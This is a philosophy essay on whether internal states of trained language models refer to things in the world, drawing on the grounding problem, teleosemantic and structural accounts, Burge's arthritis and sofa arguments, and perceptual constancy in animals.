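# Whether external reference can anchor the concepts of learned AI systems

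## What it means for a learned system's concept to refer

Reference is the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing it is about. The name "Paris" refers to a city, and so does a thought about Paris. Philosophers have long argued over what makes this so, mostly for human speakers. Neural networks, the learned programs behind most present-day AI, have given them a new case. Researchers find internal states in text-trained networks that respond when the text is about a particular subject, such as bridges. Is such a state about bridges, about the word "bridge", or about nothing until a person interprets it?

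The phrases a model's internal state responds to are evidence of whether it tracks the word "bridge" or actual bridges. If it responds to "contract bridge", the card game, but not to "the span across the strait", it tracks the word. If it does the reverse, it tracks bridges, or at least what people write about them. But someone who holds that meaning comes only from interpreters can accept any such result and still deny that the state is about anything. To get further, we need to know where such states come from, and then what reference requires.

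### Where the states come from

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. This output is the unit's activation for that input. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every word.

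A language model, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might follow, P(token_i | token_1, …, token_(i−1)). Its error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If "Bridge" follows "the Golden Gate" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, the error would be about 0.1. During training, an optimisation algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over text that may run to trillions of words.

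A programmer who names a variable "bridge_length" has decided what it is for, but nobody tells a network what its internal states should stand for. Engineers choose the network's size, its training text and its measure of error, and the training algorithm works from the error alone. If a pattern of activation comes to respond to bridges, it does so because responding that way helped to lower the error. Whoever finds the pattern, which researchers call a feature, adds the label "bridge" later. The pattern can be called a concept in a thin sense, a reusable internal state that the system uses to sort or reason about a subject, without suggesting that the system is conscious. But the network's makers didn't intend the pattern to stand for anything, so their intentions can't settle what it refers to.

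### Reference, concepts and understanding

Asking whether a network "really" has the concept of a bridge can mean asking whether one of its internal states refers to bridges, or whether the network understands what a bridge is. It is possible to refer to something while understanding very little about it. When a child asks what an electron is, the question is about electrons, even though the child knows almost nothing about them. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that states inside language models can refer, but they explicitly do not claim that the models understand anything.

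The referent, the thing that a state is about, does not seem to settle on its own which concept the state is. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, and people had both concepts before anyone knew that. Other concepts have no referent. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although it has no referent, and that its meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, similarly argues that a model can treat "Golden Gate Bridge" as more than three adjacent words because the name comes with a city, a look, a history and a set of human practices. Rhee takes reference to be a matter of that whole profile more than of a single link between a word and an object.

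Still, the referent may constrain a concept without exhausting it. This matters because a system's theory can be false of its subject only if something outside the theory anchors the concept. The theory consists of the generalisations about the subject that a network's parameters embody, whether or not the system can state them. Suppose a network's theory includes the generalisation that all suspension bridges are red. If the theory fixes what its concept of a suspension bridge is about, then the concept is about red suspension bridges and the system has made no mistake. The system is wrong about suspension bridges if the bridges themselves fix what the concept is about.

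### The grounding problem

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gave the standard form of the doubt about whether a machine's states mean anything by themselves. Harnad was criticizing symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. The output may make sense to us, but so does a book, and a book's meaning comes from its readers. Harnad calls such meaning parasitic and asks how meaning could be intrinsic to the system.

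Harnad illustrates the problem with the attempt to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. This would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language, though cryptologists manage something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a language they already know and their experience of life. Harnad thinks nobody could learn a first language this way, because every definition leads only to more unknown shapes. He proposes that basic symbols such as "horse" name categories that the system can pick out from sensory input, and that descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z" define the remaining symbols.

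Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers and are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols. Training draws the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts together. In an example from Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), "age" ends up near "epoch" and far from "coffee". But nearness is still only a relation among vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate Harnad's question as the vector grounding problem: how can vectors that a machine handles purely by their numerical values refer to anything in the world without an outside interpreter giving them meaning? They also reject Harnad's remedy, because linking the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse links one representation to another and doesn't explain what connects the image to horses. For the same reason, they hold that cameras and robot bodies are neither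 necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

The best-known argument that a system can't learn meaning from text alone is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can evoke. To understand e is to retrieve i. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it replies with the kind of thing B used to say ("Cool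 idea, great job!"). But when A is being chased by an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of a couple of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything except other signals.

Part of this argument is a prediction that a learner with access only to form will eventually reveal that it doesn't understand. Bender and Koller gave the message about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction hasn't held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that later models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they retell the story so that A need never notice the swap. However, those models have usually had further training on human judgements, and Bender and Koller exempt systems that learn from more than form. Better answers also don't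 refute the claim that the octopus's messages would have no meaning of their own, however good they were. But the story is persuasive partly because the octopus is a creature with a mind, which leads readers to ask whether it understands. Someone may agree that it doesn't understand "coconut" and still wonder whether some state in it, after years of messages about coconuts, has come to be about coconuts.

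### What could make a state refer

A metasemantics is an account of what gives a word or a state its content. Three kinds could plausibly explain the bridge state's content.

People can refer to a thing even when they know little about it or have false beliefs about it. Suppose parents name their baby Rosa, and an aunt mentions Rosa to a neighbour who has never seen her. The neighbour thinks Rosa is three years old, when she is three weeks old, and asks how she is sleeping, but the question is still about that baby. As Millière and Buckner summarise them, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained such cases by a causal chain of use that runs back to an initial naming, or "baptism". This is a form of externalism, the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on the speaker's history, surroundings or community. Tyler Burge's case of a patient with mistaken beliefs about arthritis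 extends externalism from words to thoughts.

Kripke's account is attractive for language models because the text they learn from is full of words that already refer. If a model is one more link in the chain, the word "bridge" in its output refers too. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker had, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. A bigger problem for the question about internal states is that the chain links uses of public words, and no initial act of naming ever gave an activation a referent. The chain may secure the reference of the word the model prints without settling what happens inside the model to produce it. Rhee makes a similar objection, that a history of use does not explain what internal organisation lets inherited reference guide a model's behaviour.

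**Information plus selected function.** A dog learns that the jingle of keys means a walk. Some state in its brain now switches on at the jingle and sends it to the door. The state carries information about walks, since in this house jingling and walks go together, and learning kept the state because walks followed. When the owner picks up the keys to drive to work, the state switches on anyway, and it is wrong. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed the best-known accounts of this type, in which a state's function is whatever past effect explains why evolution or learning kept it. Coelho Mollo and Millière put the core of them into two conditions. For a state to refer to a thing:

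1. the state must carry information about the thing, through a causal connection that may be long and indirect;
2. evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carries that information, which the system puts to use.

If carrying information were enough for representation, representation would be far too common, because every effect carries information about its causes. The dog's state would also represent whatever sets it off, either a walk or a drive to work, so it could never be mistaken. The history of selection supplies a standard by which the state can be wrong.

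A model that learns only from text has no contact with bridges, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think it meets the information condition indirectly, because bridges affect what people write and that writing shapes the model's weights. Most people know about enriched uranium only through others, yet they can still refer to it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it, because human authors supply all the grounding. The uranium example weakens that argument, since so much human reference is also second-hand. Williams (2025) raises a stronger objection in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* People write about things that are absent, past, merely possible or fictional, so the word "bridge" is poor evidence that a bridge is nearby.

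The selection condition is harder to meet, because next-token prediction rewards the right token, whatever the facts about bridges. Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main case on a later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers and an algorithm makes the preferred kind more probable. If the judges prefer the more accurate answer, states that track the facts survive because they do so. How closely the judges' preferences follow the facts is a separate question. Grindrod objected that such a marginal procedure could hardly determine whether a state is about anything. They reply that they are not trying to explain what makes the models impressive, and that quite simple animals have states with content. They also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in limited domains, because there are far more ways to word a fact than there are facts, so tracking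 the fact itself is an efficient way to predict the wording.

They accept an odd consequence of giving history this much weight. Suppose an untrained network's random initial weights happened to equal those of a fully trained network. The two would behave identically, but only the trained network's states would refer. If that is right, establishing reference requires knowing the training history as well as the weights and activations.

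On a metro map, if one dot lies between two others on the red line, its station lies between the other two stations. A set of states structurally matches a set of things in this way if the two can be paired off so that whenever a relation R holds between two states, a relation S holds between their counterparts. R and S can be quite different relations. Williams discusses an experiment by Abdou and colleagues, who took three language models trained on text and compared the activations that colour words produce with the colours' positions in a standard three-dimensional colour space. The match was modest but statistically significant, and words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations.

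*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers a generous reading of such shared structure, on which the right patterns of co-occurrence, with the right causes, may be all that grounding requires. Williams thinks a match by itself isn't enough, because structures match other structures everywhere, often by accident. A metro map represents the network when a traveller uses it to navigate and gets lost where it is wrong. Likewise, the system has to use the match, and its success has to depend on it. Even a real match may be indirect. If people's use of colour words mirrors the colours, a state that mirrors the usage will mirror the colours too, and the usage alone may explain the model's success. This again raises the question of whether the state refers to the colours or to the words for them, which can't be settled by geometry.

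Information plus selected function looks like the most useful of these accounts for a state inside a network. It applies to states nobody named and gives a standard for when a state is in error. Its weak point is the "because" in the second condition, since training often keeps a state for reasons nobody has checked.

### Why it matters what a state tracks

People who interpret a network through its concepts act on the labels they give those concepts. Researchers train probes, small models that detect a given property from a network's activations, and some have hoped to use them to tell whether a system treats a statement as true. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose results Millière and Buckner describe, tested truth probes on negations of the statements used in training, and the probes did worse than chance. The probes had apparently learned a proxy, a property that coincides with the intended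 one in training but not elsewhere. The proxy may have been something like being a simple, positive sentence of the sort found on Wikipedia. Anyone who used such a probe to check a system's honesty might therefore have been detecting that kind of sentence instead.

Steering, in which someone raises or lowers an activation to change what a system does, runs the same risk. If the state labeled "bridge" tracks only the word, the system may still plan a route over a real bridge after someone turns that state down. In a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a network's training is so unlike a human life that its states may have contents that match no human concept. "Bridge" would then be the closest available label. It would fit most of the text anyone had tried, and the person steering the system would discover where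 it didn't fit from the system's later behavior.

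## The arthritis patient who partly misunderstands the concept

If the bridges themselves fix what a concept of bridges is about, someone can have the concept and still be wrong about bridges. The American philosopher Tyler Burge built an argument on an ordinary mistake of this kind, a patient's belief that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Burge was arguing against individualism, which he later defined as the view that a person's kinds of mental representation don't depend on any relation to "a wider reality" (quoted in *Tyler Burge’s Main Claims*, a 2011 teaching handout from National Tsing Hua University). Individualism implies that two people who match in every internal respect must think the same thoughts, but Burge describes two such people whose thoughts differ.

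### One patient, two communities

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, begins with a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a fair amount about it. He correctly thinks that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiffening joints are a symptom, that there are various kinds of arthritis, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also thinks he now has it in his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this can't be right, because arthritis is specifically an inflammation of the joints, a fact the man could have found in any dictionary. The man is surprised, gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

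Most people would say that this man had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagines the man living the same life in a different community, up to the moment when he first tells the doctor of his fear. He has the same diseases, pains and mental images, and he hears and says the same words at the same times. In both versions he picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nothing he came across counted for or against applying it to a thigh. But in the imagined community, doctors, dictionary writers and informed laypeople use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. They may have no word for what we call arthritis, or one that laypeople seldom use.

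Burge argues that when the man in that community says "I have arthritis in the thigh", he has no belief about arthritis, since it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. The people around him don't use "arthritis" to mean arthritis, and no other word he knows means it either. His word applies to a different set of conditions, so he has a different belief, which happens to be true. He also has a different belief when he says that his father had arthritis. Nothing inside the two men differs, so Burge concludes that their thoughts differ because their communities do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes this social form of externalism as the view that the contents of our attitudes depend essentially on the norms of our social environments.

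Matching inner states can be different thoughts, much as a banknote and a perfect forgery can match fibre for fibre when only the banknote is money, because it came from the central bank. Each is still entirely inside somebody's wallet. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, makes a similar point against Hilary Putnam's remark that meanings "just ain't in the head". It argues that for Burge, meanings are in the head, but the world outside helps to determine which meanings they are.

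If the patient's own beliefs fixed his concept instead, his concept of arthritis would have covered the thigh all along. He would have been right that he had arthritis there, and the doctor who contradicted him would have been talking about something else. But the patient thinks the doctor has told him that he was wrong.

### Competence and correction

Burge describes the patient as rational, intelligent and generally competent in English, and the argument needs him to be. Suppose a tourist who has mixed up two English words asks a waiter for a bowl of soap, wants it hot, and asks for a spoon. Everything he does with the word except say it fits soup, so we say that he has the wrong word for a thing he understands. Most of what the patient believes fits arthritis, so we describe him as thinking about arthritis. The case doesn't show how many of those beliefs he could lose before we stopped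 describing him that way, and there may be no exact number.

The patient is also ready for others to correct him. *Individualism and Interpretation* describes a man who isn't. This man calls stools "chairs", keeps doing so after people point out that this isn't standard, and makes his private usage clear to anyone who might be confused. On this account, it would be perverse to say that he has a false belief about stools, because he just means something different by "chair".

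Cappelen and Deutsch argue in *Reference Without Deference* that many philosophers misread Burge when they take deference to be what gives the patient the concept of arthritis. On that reading, the patient means whatever the doctors mean because he is willing to let them decide. Cappelen and Deutsch point out that the word "deference" and its relatives don't occur anywhere in the 1979 paper, where Burge simply stipulates that "arthritis" has a different meaning in the other community. They also distinguish two attitudes that are easily confused. Epistemic deference is giving high credence to what the experts say about arthritis, which is usually sensible, while semantic deference is wanting to refer to whatever the experts refer to when they use the word.

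Cappelen and Deutsch think people can share a referent without either attitude. A man who believes religious gurus are the real experts on arthritis, and listens to them instead of doctors, can still use "arthritis" to talk about arthritis. The same point holds for names, which involve no experts. Max knows little about Alfred except that he is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin had been named "Alfred" and had ended up in the same job, Max's thoughts would have been about the twin, even though Max's physical history would have been the same.

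*Mental Content Externalism and Social Understanding* (2012) reads Burge as relying on deference after all, and bases an objection on this. It considers a person whose understanding of a word is partial but not mistaken, and his double in another community. On its reading, Burge holds that the person has our concept and his double doesn't, because only the person is willing to defer to our understanding of the word. But both might defer to the same understanding if someone offered them the same alternatives. In that case, the article argues, Burge must accept that they have the same concept.

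This objection isn't aimed at the arthritis patient, who is mistaken as well as ignorant, but his case raises a similar problem for anyone who explains it by deference. Until the doctor speaks, the two men have the same dispositions, including a willingness to listen to doctors, so that willingness can't explain why they have different concepts. The difference is that each man took his word from a different practice. The patient's readiness to be corrected therefore seems to indicate that he is using the common word instead of a private one, more than it determines what the word means.

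### Doubting what everyone believes about sofas

In "Intellectual Norms and Foundations of Mind" (1986), Burge describes a thinker whom no dictionary could correct. *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* (Greenberg, 2007) summarises the case. A woman uses the word "sofa" fluently and knows that everyone takes sofas to be furniture for sitting on, but she comes to believe that everyone is wrong and that sofas are really religious artifacts or works of art. She offers this as a hypothesis that people could test empirically. She might predict, for example, that old household inventories list sofas with the paintings rather than the chairs.

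The woman who believes that sofas are works of art is almost certainly wrong, but her belief is still about sofas. The rest of the argument resembles the one about arthritis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out their common structure, following a later statement by Burge. We start with a person who can think about a kind of thing without knowing everything about its nature. We then imagine surroundings in which the person's mistaken beliefs are true, although the person can't tell the difference. Finally, we judge that a person in those surroundings couldn't think about the original kind. In the sofa case, the imagined surroundings contain no sofas, only works of art that look like sofas and are called "sofas". Unless the woman there acquired the concept in some other way, she has no thoughts about sofas, and her theory is true of something else.

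Deference can't explain how the woman in the actual world can think about sofas, because she doesn't defer to anyone. She knows how other people apply the word and what they believe about sofas, and she thinks they are mistaken. She has already considered anything an upholsterer could tell her about the ordinary view. Greenberg adds that the argument doesn't seem to require the rest of the community to keep believing the ordinary view, though Burge doesn't address this explicitly. If she convinced everyone, it would be natural to say that people had changed their minds about sofas.

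Like the sofa theorist, the man who calls stools "chairs" knows the common usage and refuses to follow it. But he has only announced how he will use a word, so no discovery about stools could show that he is wrong. The sofa theorist has made a claim about the same objects that other people sit on, and a study of how people use those objects could refute it. She won't defer to experts just because they are experts, but she accepts that evidence might prove her wrong.

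The "intellectual norms" of Burge's title are, roughly, the standards of responsible inquiry. According to Rattan's *Intellect and Concept* (2010), Burge opens the paper by asking whether a person can rationally doubt a necessary truth, and he thinks that "a deep source of interest" in the arguments against individualism is that they help us understand these norms. The sofa case suggests that the norms apply even to the beliefs we use to explain what a word means. A community's agreement can settle how people use the word "sofa" at a given time, but a person can still rationally doubt the community's account of sofas.

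According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can theorise as the sofa theorist does and still fully grasp the concept of a sofa. Greenberg thinks she arguably loses her mastery of the concept when she comes to reject people's most central belief about sofas. If the encyclopedia is right, hers isn't a case of incomplete understanding, which is thinking with a concept that one hasn't fully grasped. Either way, she is still thinking about sofas, although her beliefs no longer describe them correctly even in outline.

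### What keeps a thought on its subject

Since the thinker's beliefs can be this far off, something else has to connect the thought to its subject. For a natural kind such as water, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions possible connections such as causal contact with samples, communication with other people, and theorising about it. We can call such a connection an "epistemic hook", though the phrase isn't a quotation from Burge. In a passage the encyclopedia quotes, he wrote of "a network of relations that the individual bears to his physical or social surroundings". In *Other Bodies* (1982) he set out to show how a person's mental states depend on the physical environment, or "on specification, by his fellows, of the nature of that environment".

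The patient seems to be connected to arthritis in two ways, since he has the disease in his wrists and ankles and he learned the word from other people. But the disease can't explain the difference between him and his double, because the double has the same disease in the same joints. Every arthritic joint also belongs to the wider class of rheumatoid ailments, so contact with such joints doesn't determine which class a person is thinking about. In this case, the link through other people determines it. That doesn't make the social link basic in every case, and Burge later argued that perception can connect an individual to things more directly.

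### One referent, two concepts

Hooks tie a concept to its referent, but there must be more to a concept than its referent, since "the morning star" and "the evening star" express two concepts of one planet, Venus. The reason comes from a puzzle that goes back to Gottlob Frege, which uses the old names "Phosphorus" for the morning star and "Hesperus" for the evening star. A person can believe that Hesperus is Hesperus and doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If each concept were nothing more than its referent, Rattan explains, these would be the same thought, and she would be believing and doubting it at once. That would make her incoherent, but a person can have this doubt coherently if she hasn't learned enough astronomy.

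This doesn't conflict with the argument about arthritis, which needs only the principle that people with the same concept are thinking about the same thing. The patient's word and his double's word apply to different conditions, so the two men have different concepts. It doesn't follow that any two people thinking about the same thing have the same concept.

However, Frege's puzzle also creates a difficulty for incomplete understanding. Rattan states the principle behind the puzzle, which he calls transparency, roughly as follows:

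If p and q are the same thought, a conceptual norm requires anyone who can think both to take non-conflicting attitudes to them.

The norm is "conceptual" because it comes from the fact that p and q are the same thought. Rattan assumes, for the sake of argument, that the concept of a valid argument is the concept of an argument whose conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true. A student believes that an argument is valid if and only if it is valid, but doubts that an argument is valid if and only if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are. On Rattan's assumption, she believes and doubts the same thought. If her doubt can be rational, as defenders of incomplete understanding think, then transparency fails for concepts. Yet the reason for distinguishing concepts from their referents was that transparency fails for Hesperus and Phosphorus.

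We could say that the student doesn't understand enough to have the thought she seems to doubt, give up transparency, or deny that a concept is identical to its definition. The last option seems best for arthritis. "Arthritis" and "inflammation of the joints" may pick out the same condition but express different concepts, as the two names for Venus do. The patient can then deny without contradiction that arthritis occurs only in joints. This is harder to say about validity, because its definition looks like all there is to know about it. Rattan still defends incomplete understanding. He thinks that philosophers who identify concepts with patterns of use or with referents overlook that intellectual norms help make a concept the one it is.

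### Misusing a word or misunderstanding a concept

Kent Bach objected in 1988 to the idea that someone can think with a concept he incompletely understands. In a note that Rattan quotes, Bach says it is clear enough how someone can use a *word* without fully understanding it, but Bach has no idea "what it is to understand a concept over and above possessing it". On Bach's view, if the patient can already think about arthritis, it is unclear what further understanding he lacks.

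The traditional answer is that the patient lacks the correct analysis of the concept. Rattan explains why this may not satisfy Bach. A person must already be thinking with the concept of validity to wonder whether valid arguments are the ones whose conclusions are true whenever their premises are. Getting the answer wrong seems to require having the concept, so it is hard to see how a wrong answer could count against having the concept fully.

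Greenberg (2010) gives a better answer in *Thoughts Without Masters*. He contrasts two accounts of what it takes for a thought to involve a concept. On the "achievement view", the thinker must be disposed to accomplish something, such as making certain inferences or sorting objects correctly. On the "responsibility view", which he prefers, the thinker must be responsible to a standard associated with the concept. People can be responsible to standards they can't meet, just as a speed limit applies to a driver who missed the sign.

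Greenberg's view gives Bach the distinction he couldn't find. The patient possesses the concept because his beliefs are answerable to the standard for arthritis, and by that standard his belief about his thigh is mistaken. His understanding is incomplete because he can't yet apply the standard correctly. But Greenberg's view needs an account of what makes someone responsible to one standard instead of another. Legislators set the speed limit, and perhaps a community sets the standard for "arthritis" in a similar way. It's less obvious what makes the sofa theorist responsible to a particular standard, since he accepts the community's word but rejects its account of what sofas are.

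Bach's distinction between words and concepts also suggests a different reply to Burge. Perhaps the patient fully understands a concept of his own, which covers ailments of both joints and thighs. His belief would then be true, and he would only have used the wrong word for it, like the tourist with his soap. McKinsey grants that the patient seems, before the doctor corrects him, to believe he has arthritis in his thigh. He then asks whether the argument shows that the contents of beliefs depend on the believer's surroundings.

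One problem with the reply is that the patient uses the same word for all his other beliefs about the disease. If "arthritis" expresses a private, wider concept when he talks about his thigh, then presumably it does so when he talks about his wrists, and he has never had a belief about arthritis as such. The reply also makes his reaction to the doctor puzzling. The tourist still wants his soup after being corrected. If the doctor had corrected only the patient's English, the patient could likewise have kept his belief and asked for the proper word. Instead he drops the belief and asks what is wrong with his thigh. This isn't conclusive, since he may have inferred from the doctor's remark that the pain in his thigh has a different cause. But the reply doesn't help with the sofa theorist, who uses the word "sofa" as everyone else does and is mistaken about sofas themselves.

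Greenberg thinks people clearly do ordinarily describe others as having thoughts with concepts they haven't mastered. An opponent can treat these descriptions as a convenient way of talking, or as really about a related concept that the thinker fully grasps. Greenberg argues that philosophers feel pressure to reinterpret the descriptions because their theories of content work only for full grasp, even though they have added a proviso about deference. In his view, the proviso doesn't rescue these theories even when people do defer, so philosophers no longer have that motive to reinterpret the cases where people don't. If he is right, reinterpretation remains possible but has little to recommend it, though a philosopher with independent reasons for tying concepts to abilities could still prefer it.

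### Concepts that no one has mastered

Greenberg thinks that people can have thoughts involving a concept they only partly understand without deferring to anyone who understands it completely. His best example is Isaac Newton, who had many correct thoughts about limits when he developed the calculus. The limit of a series is the value that its running total approaches, so the limit of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on is 1. But Newton's attempts to explain what a limit is were confused, and arguably no one else at the time fully grasped the concept either, so he had no expert to defer to.

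Greenberg gives other examples. People in pre-scientific societies could apparently think something was gold, although they weren't disposed to think it shared an underlying nature with other samples of gold. Before most judges had come across economics, some arguably reasoned that a precaution should be taken when its expected utility was greater than its cost. A person can also master a concept at school and later forget part of it without noticing, and she won't defer to anyone because she thinks she still knows it.

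The Newton example is more convincing than the one about the judges. The judges may have had only a rough idea of weighing costs against benefits, with later readers supplying the economist's concept. In Newton's case, it seems more accurate to say that later mathematicians explained what he had tried and failed to explain than that they replaced his vague concept with a precise one. If they had replaced it, they would have changed the subject, as the doctor would have done if the patient's own beliefs had fixed what he meant by "arthritis".

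Newton's case makes the idea of an epistemic hook harder to apply. Nobody perceives a limit or comes into causal contact with one, and he couldn't have borrowed a full grasp of the concept from other people. That leaves only theorising, but a hook was meant to keep the concept fixed while the theory went wrong, and a theory can hardly do that for itself. Perhaps the particular series Newton worked on kept his concept fixed. Their limits didn't depend on what he said about limits in general, so a bad general explanation could conflict with results he had already calculated. On the responsibility view, Newton's thoughts could be answerable to a standard that nobody could yet state.

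## Animals that perceive objects without a theory of them

A frog that snaps at a fly has no community to defer to and, presumably, no general beliefs about flies. If its visual state is still about the fly, the connection must come from something other than a shared language or a theory. Burge thinks it comes from perception. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that many animals perceive the bodies around them as bodies, though they can't represent the general conditions that make such perception possible.

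### The demand for general principles

Burge's opponents hold that a creature can't represent the physical world objectively unless it can also represent some of the general conditions for doing so. He calls this view Individual Representationalism and finds it in much of twentieth-century philosophy. According to a review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he reads P. F. Strawson as requiring general criteria for telling one body from another and for recognising the same body later. He reads Donald Davidson as requiring a concept of objectivity, and with it beliefs about beliefs. By either standard, frogs and newborn babies don't perceive objects.

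W. V. Quine gave perhaps the best reason for such a demand. Suppose a child says "rabbit" whenever a rabbit appears. The rabbit's undetached parts are also present each time, and so is a brief stage in its life. The child's responses fit all of these equally well, so they don't settle what the word refers to. The difference shows only in counting and in judgements of sameness. One rabbit has many parts, and the rabbit that leaves a bush is the same one that went in, but the stage is new. A child who can't yet use plurals, numbers or the word "same" can't mark these differences. As Burge reads him, Quine concludes that nobody can represent a kind of thing without being able to represent what makes things of that kind the same or different.

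Burge uses biology to answer Quine. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he points out that animals ate, mated and found their way around before any of them represented anything. Biologists explain those activities by the things that mattered to the animals, and aggregates of undetached rabbit parts hardly figure in the explanations. When perception evolved, it therefore probably represented the things that do figure in them. This argument rules out only broad categories, so researchers still have to test what an animal can tell apart to find out what a particular state represents.

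Quine could reply that a fox that eats a rabbit also eats its parts, so the biologists are only choosing how to describe what it eats. But a similar reply undermines the demand for general principles. As Quine pointed out, someone could reinterpret the child's word "same" as "belonging to the same rabbit", which would make her sentences fit rabbit parts. Learning about plurals and identity doesn't turn responding into referring, so whatever does might also be present in animals.

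According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge's case against requiring perceivers to have a theory of objects is devastating, but he reads his opponents uncharitably. For example, Davidson described the shared reactions that give thoughts their content as prelinguistic, and Quine credited animals with an innate standard of similarity.

### How a size stays the same while its image halves

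Burge's own account depends on perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a thing or property as the same despite large changes in what reaches the senses. Take a ball 10 centimetres wide, half a metre from someone's eye. The width of its image on the retina is roughly

image width = 17 mm × (object width ÷ distance),

where 17 mm is the effective depth of a human eye. The image is therefore about 3.4 mm wide. If the ball moves back to one metre, the image halves to 1.7 mm, but the ball doesn't seem to shrink.

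A ball 5 centimetres wide at half a metre would also produce an image of 1.7 mm. The image fixes only the ratio of width to distance, which is the same for countless combinations of the two. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem. The visual system needs information about distance to recover the width. One source is convergence, the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight when both point at the ball. For eyes 6 centimetres apart, the angle is about 7 degrees at half a metre and half that at one metre. An image of 1.7 mm at one metre then gives a width of 10 centimetres, the same as before.

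Nobody does this calculation when looking at a ball. Burge thinks the processes in the visual system follow certain principles that neither the perceiver nor even the visual system represents. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he compares this to the solar system, which follows Kepler's laws without representing them.

A visual system embodies a small theory of size and distance, but on Burge's view the animal needn't grasp it. The theory can also be wrong in a particular case. An Ames room is a distorted room that looks rectangular from one spot, and a person in its far corner looks tiny. The viewer's visual system treats the room as an ordinary one, so she misperceives the person's size. She still perceives him, even though her visual system's assumption about the room is false.

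Much simpler animals have size constancy too. Adams and Maher describe research on frogs in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*. Early researchers found cells in the frog's retina that respond strongly to small, dark, moving spots, and nicknamed them "bug detectors". Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot caused by a large, distant object, but do strike at a large spot caused by a small object very close to them. Their feeding depends more on the size of the object than on the size of the spot. In *Tradução do original "Origins of Perception"* (2026), a Portuguese translation of a lecture, Burge adds that bees and spiders have constancies although they are incapable of propositional beliefs.

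### Representing a thing and reacting to a stimulus

A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the air around it warms, and the bending switches the heating off. The bacterium *E. coli* has receptors that react to temperature, setting off chemical changes that affect how it swims. The bending and the chemistry explain what happens whether or not we say that the strip or the receptor represents the temperature. Burge calls this kind of sensitivity "information registration" and thinks describing it as accurate or inaccurate explains nothing further.

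A candle held under the thermostat can switch off the heating in a cold room, because the device can't distinguish a warm room from a warm metal strip. A visual system with size constancy can make this kind of distinction. It responds differently when an image is smaller because the object is farther away than when it is smaller because the object itself is smaller. Burge argues that psychologists can't explain this without saying what the system gets right or wrong. He proposes that a sensory system perceives if and only if it has constancies, though he presents the "only if" mainly as an empirical conjecture.

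Burge's proposal conflicts with the idea that a state's selected function is enough to determine what it represents. Suppose an animal's predator detector often goes off at harmless shadows, and the extra running makes the animal stronger and more agile. The false alarms help it survive, even though no predator is there. Burge concludes that biological success and accuracy differ. The example is a problem for simple versions of the selected-function account, because the false alarms are part of why evolution kept the detector.

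Adams and Maher note that Burge still requires a perceptual state to have the function of indicating something in the environment. Constancy could then help where the history of selection is ambiguous. Frogs that caught flies also responded to spots on their retinas, so the history alone may not show which of the two a state has the function of indicating. When researchers vary the object's size separately from the spot's size, the frog's behaviour suggests that the state indicates the object.

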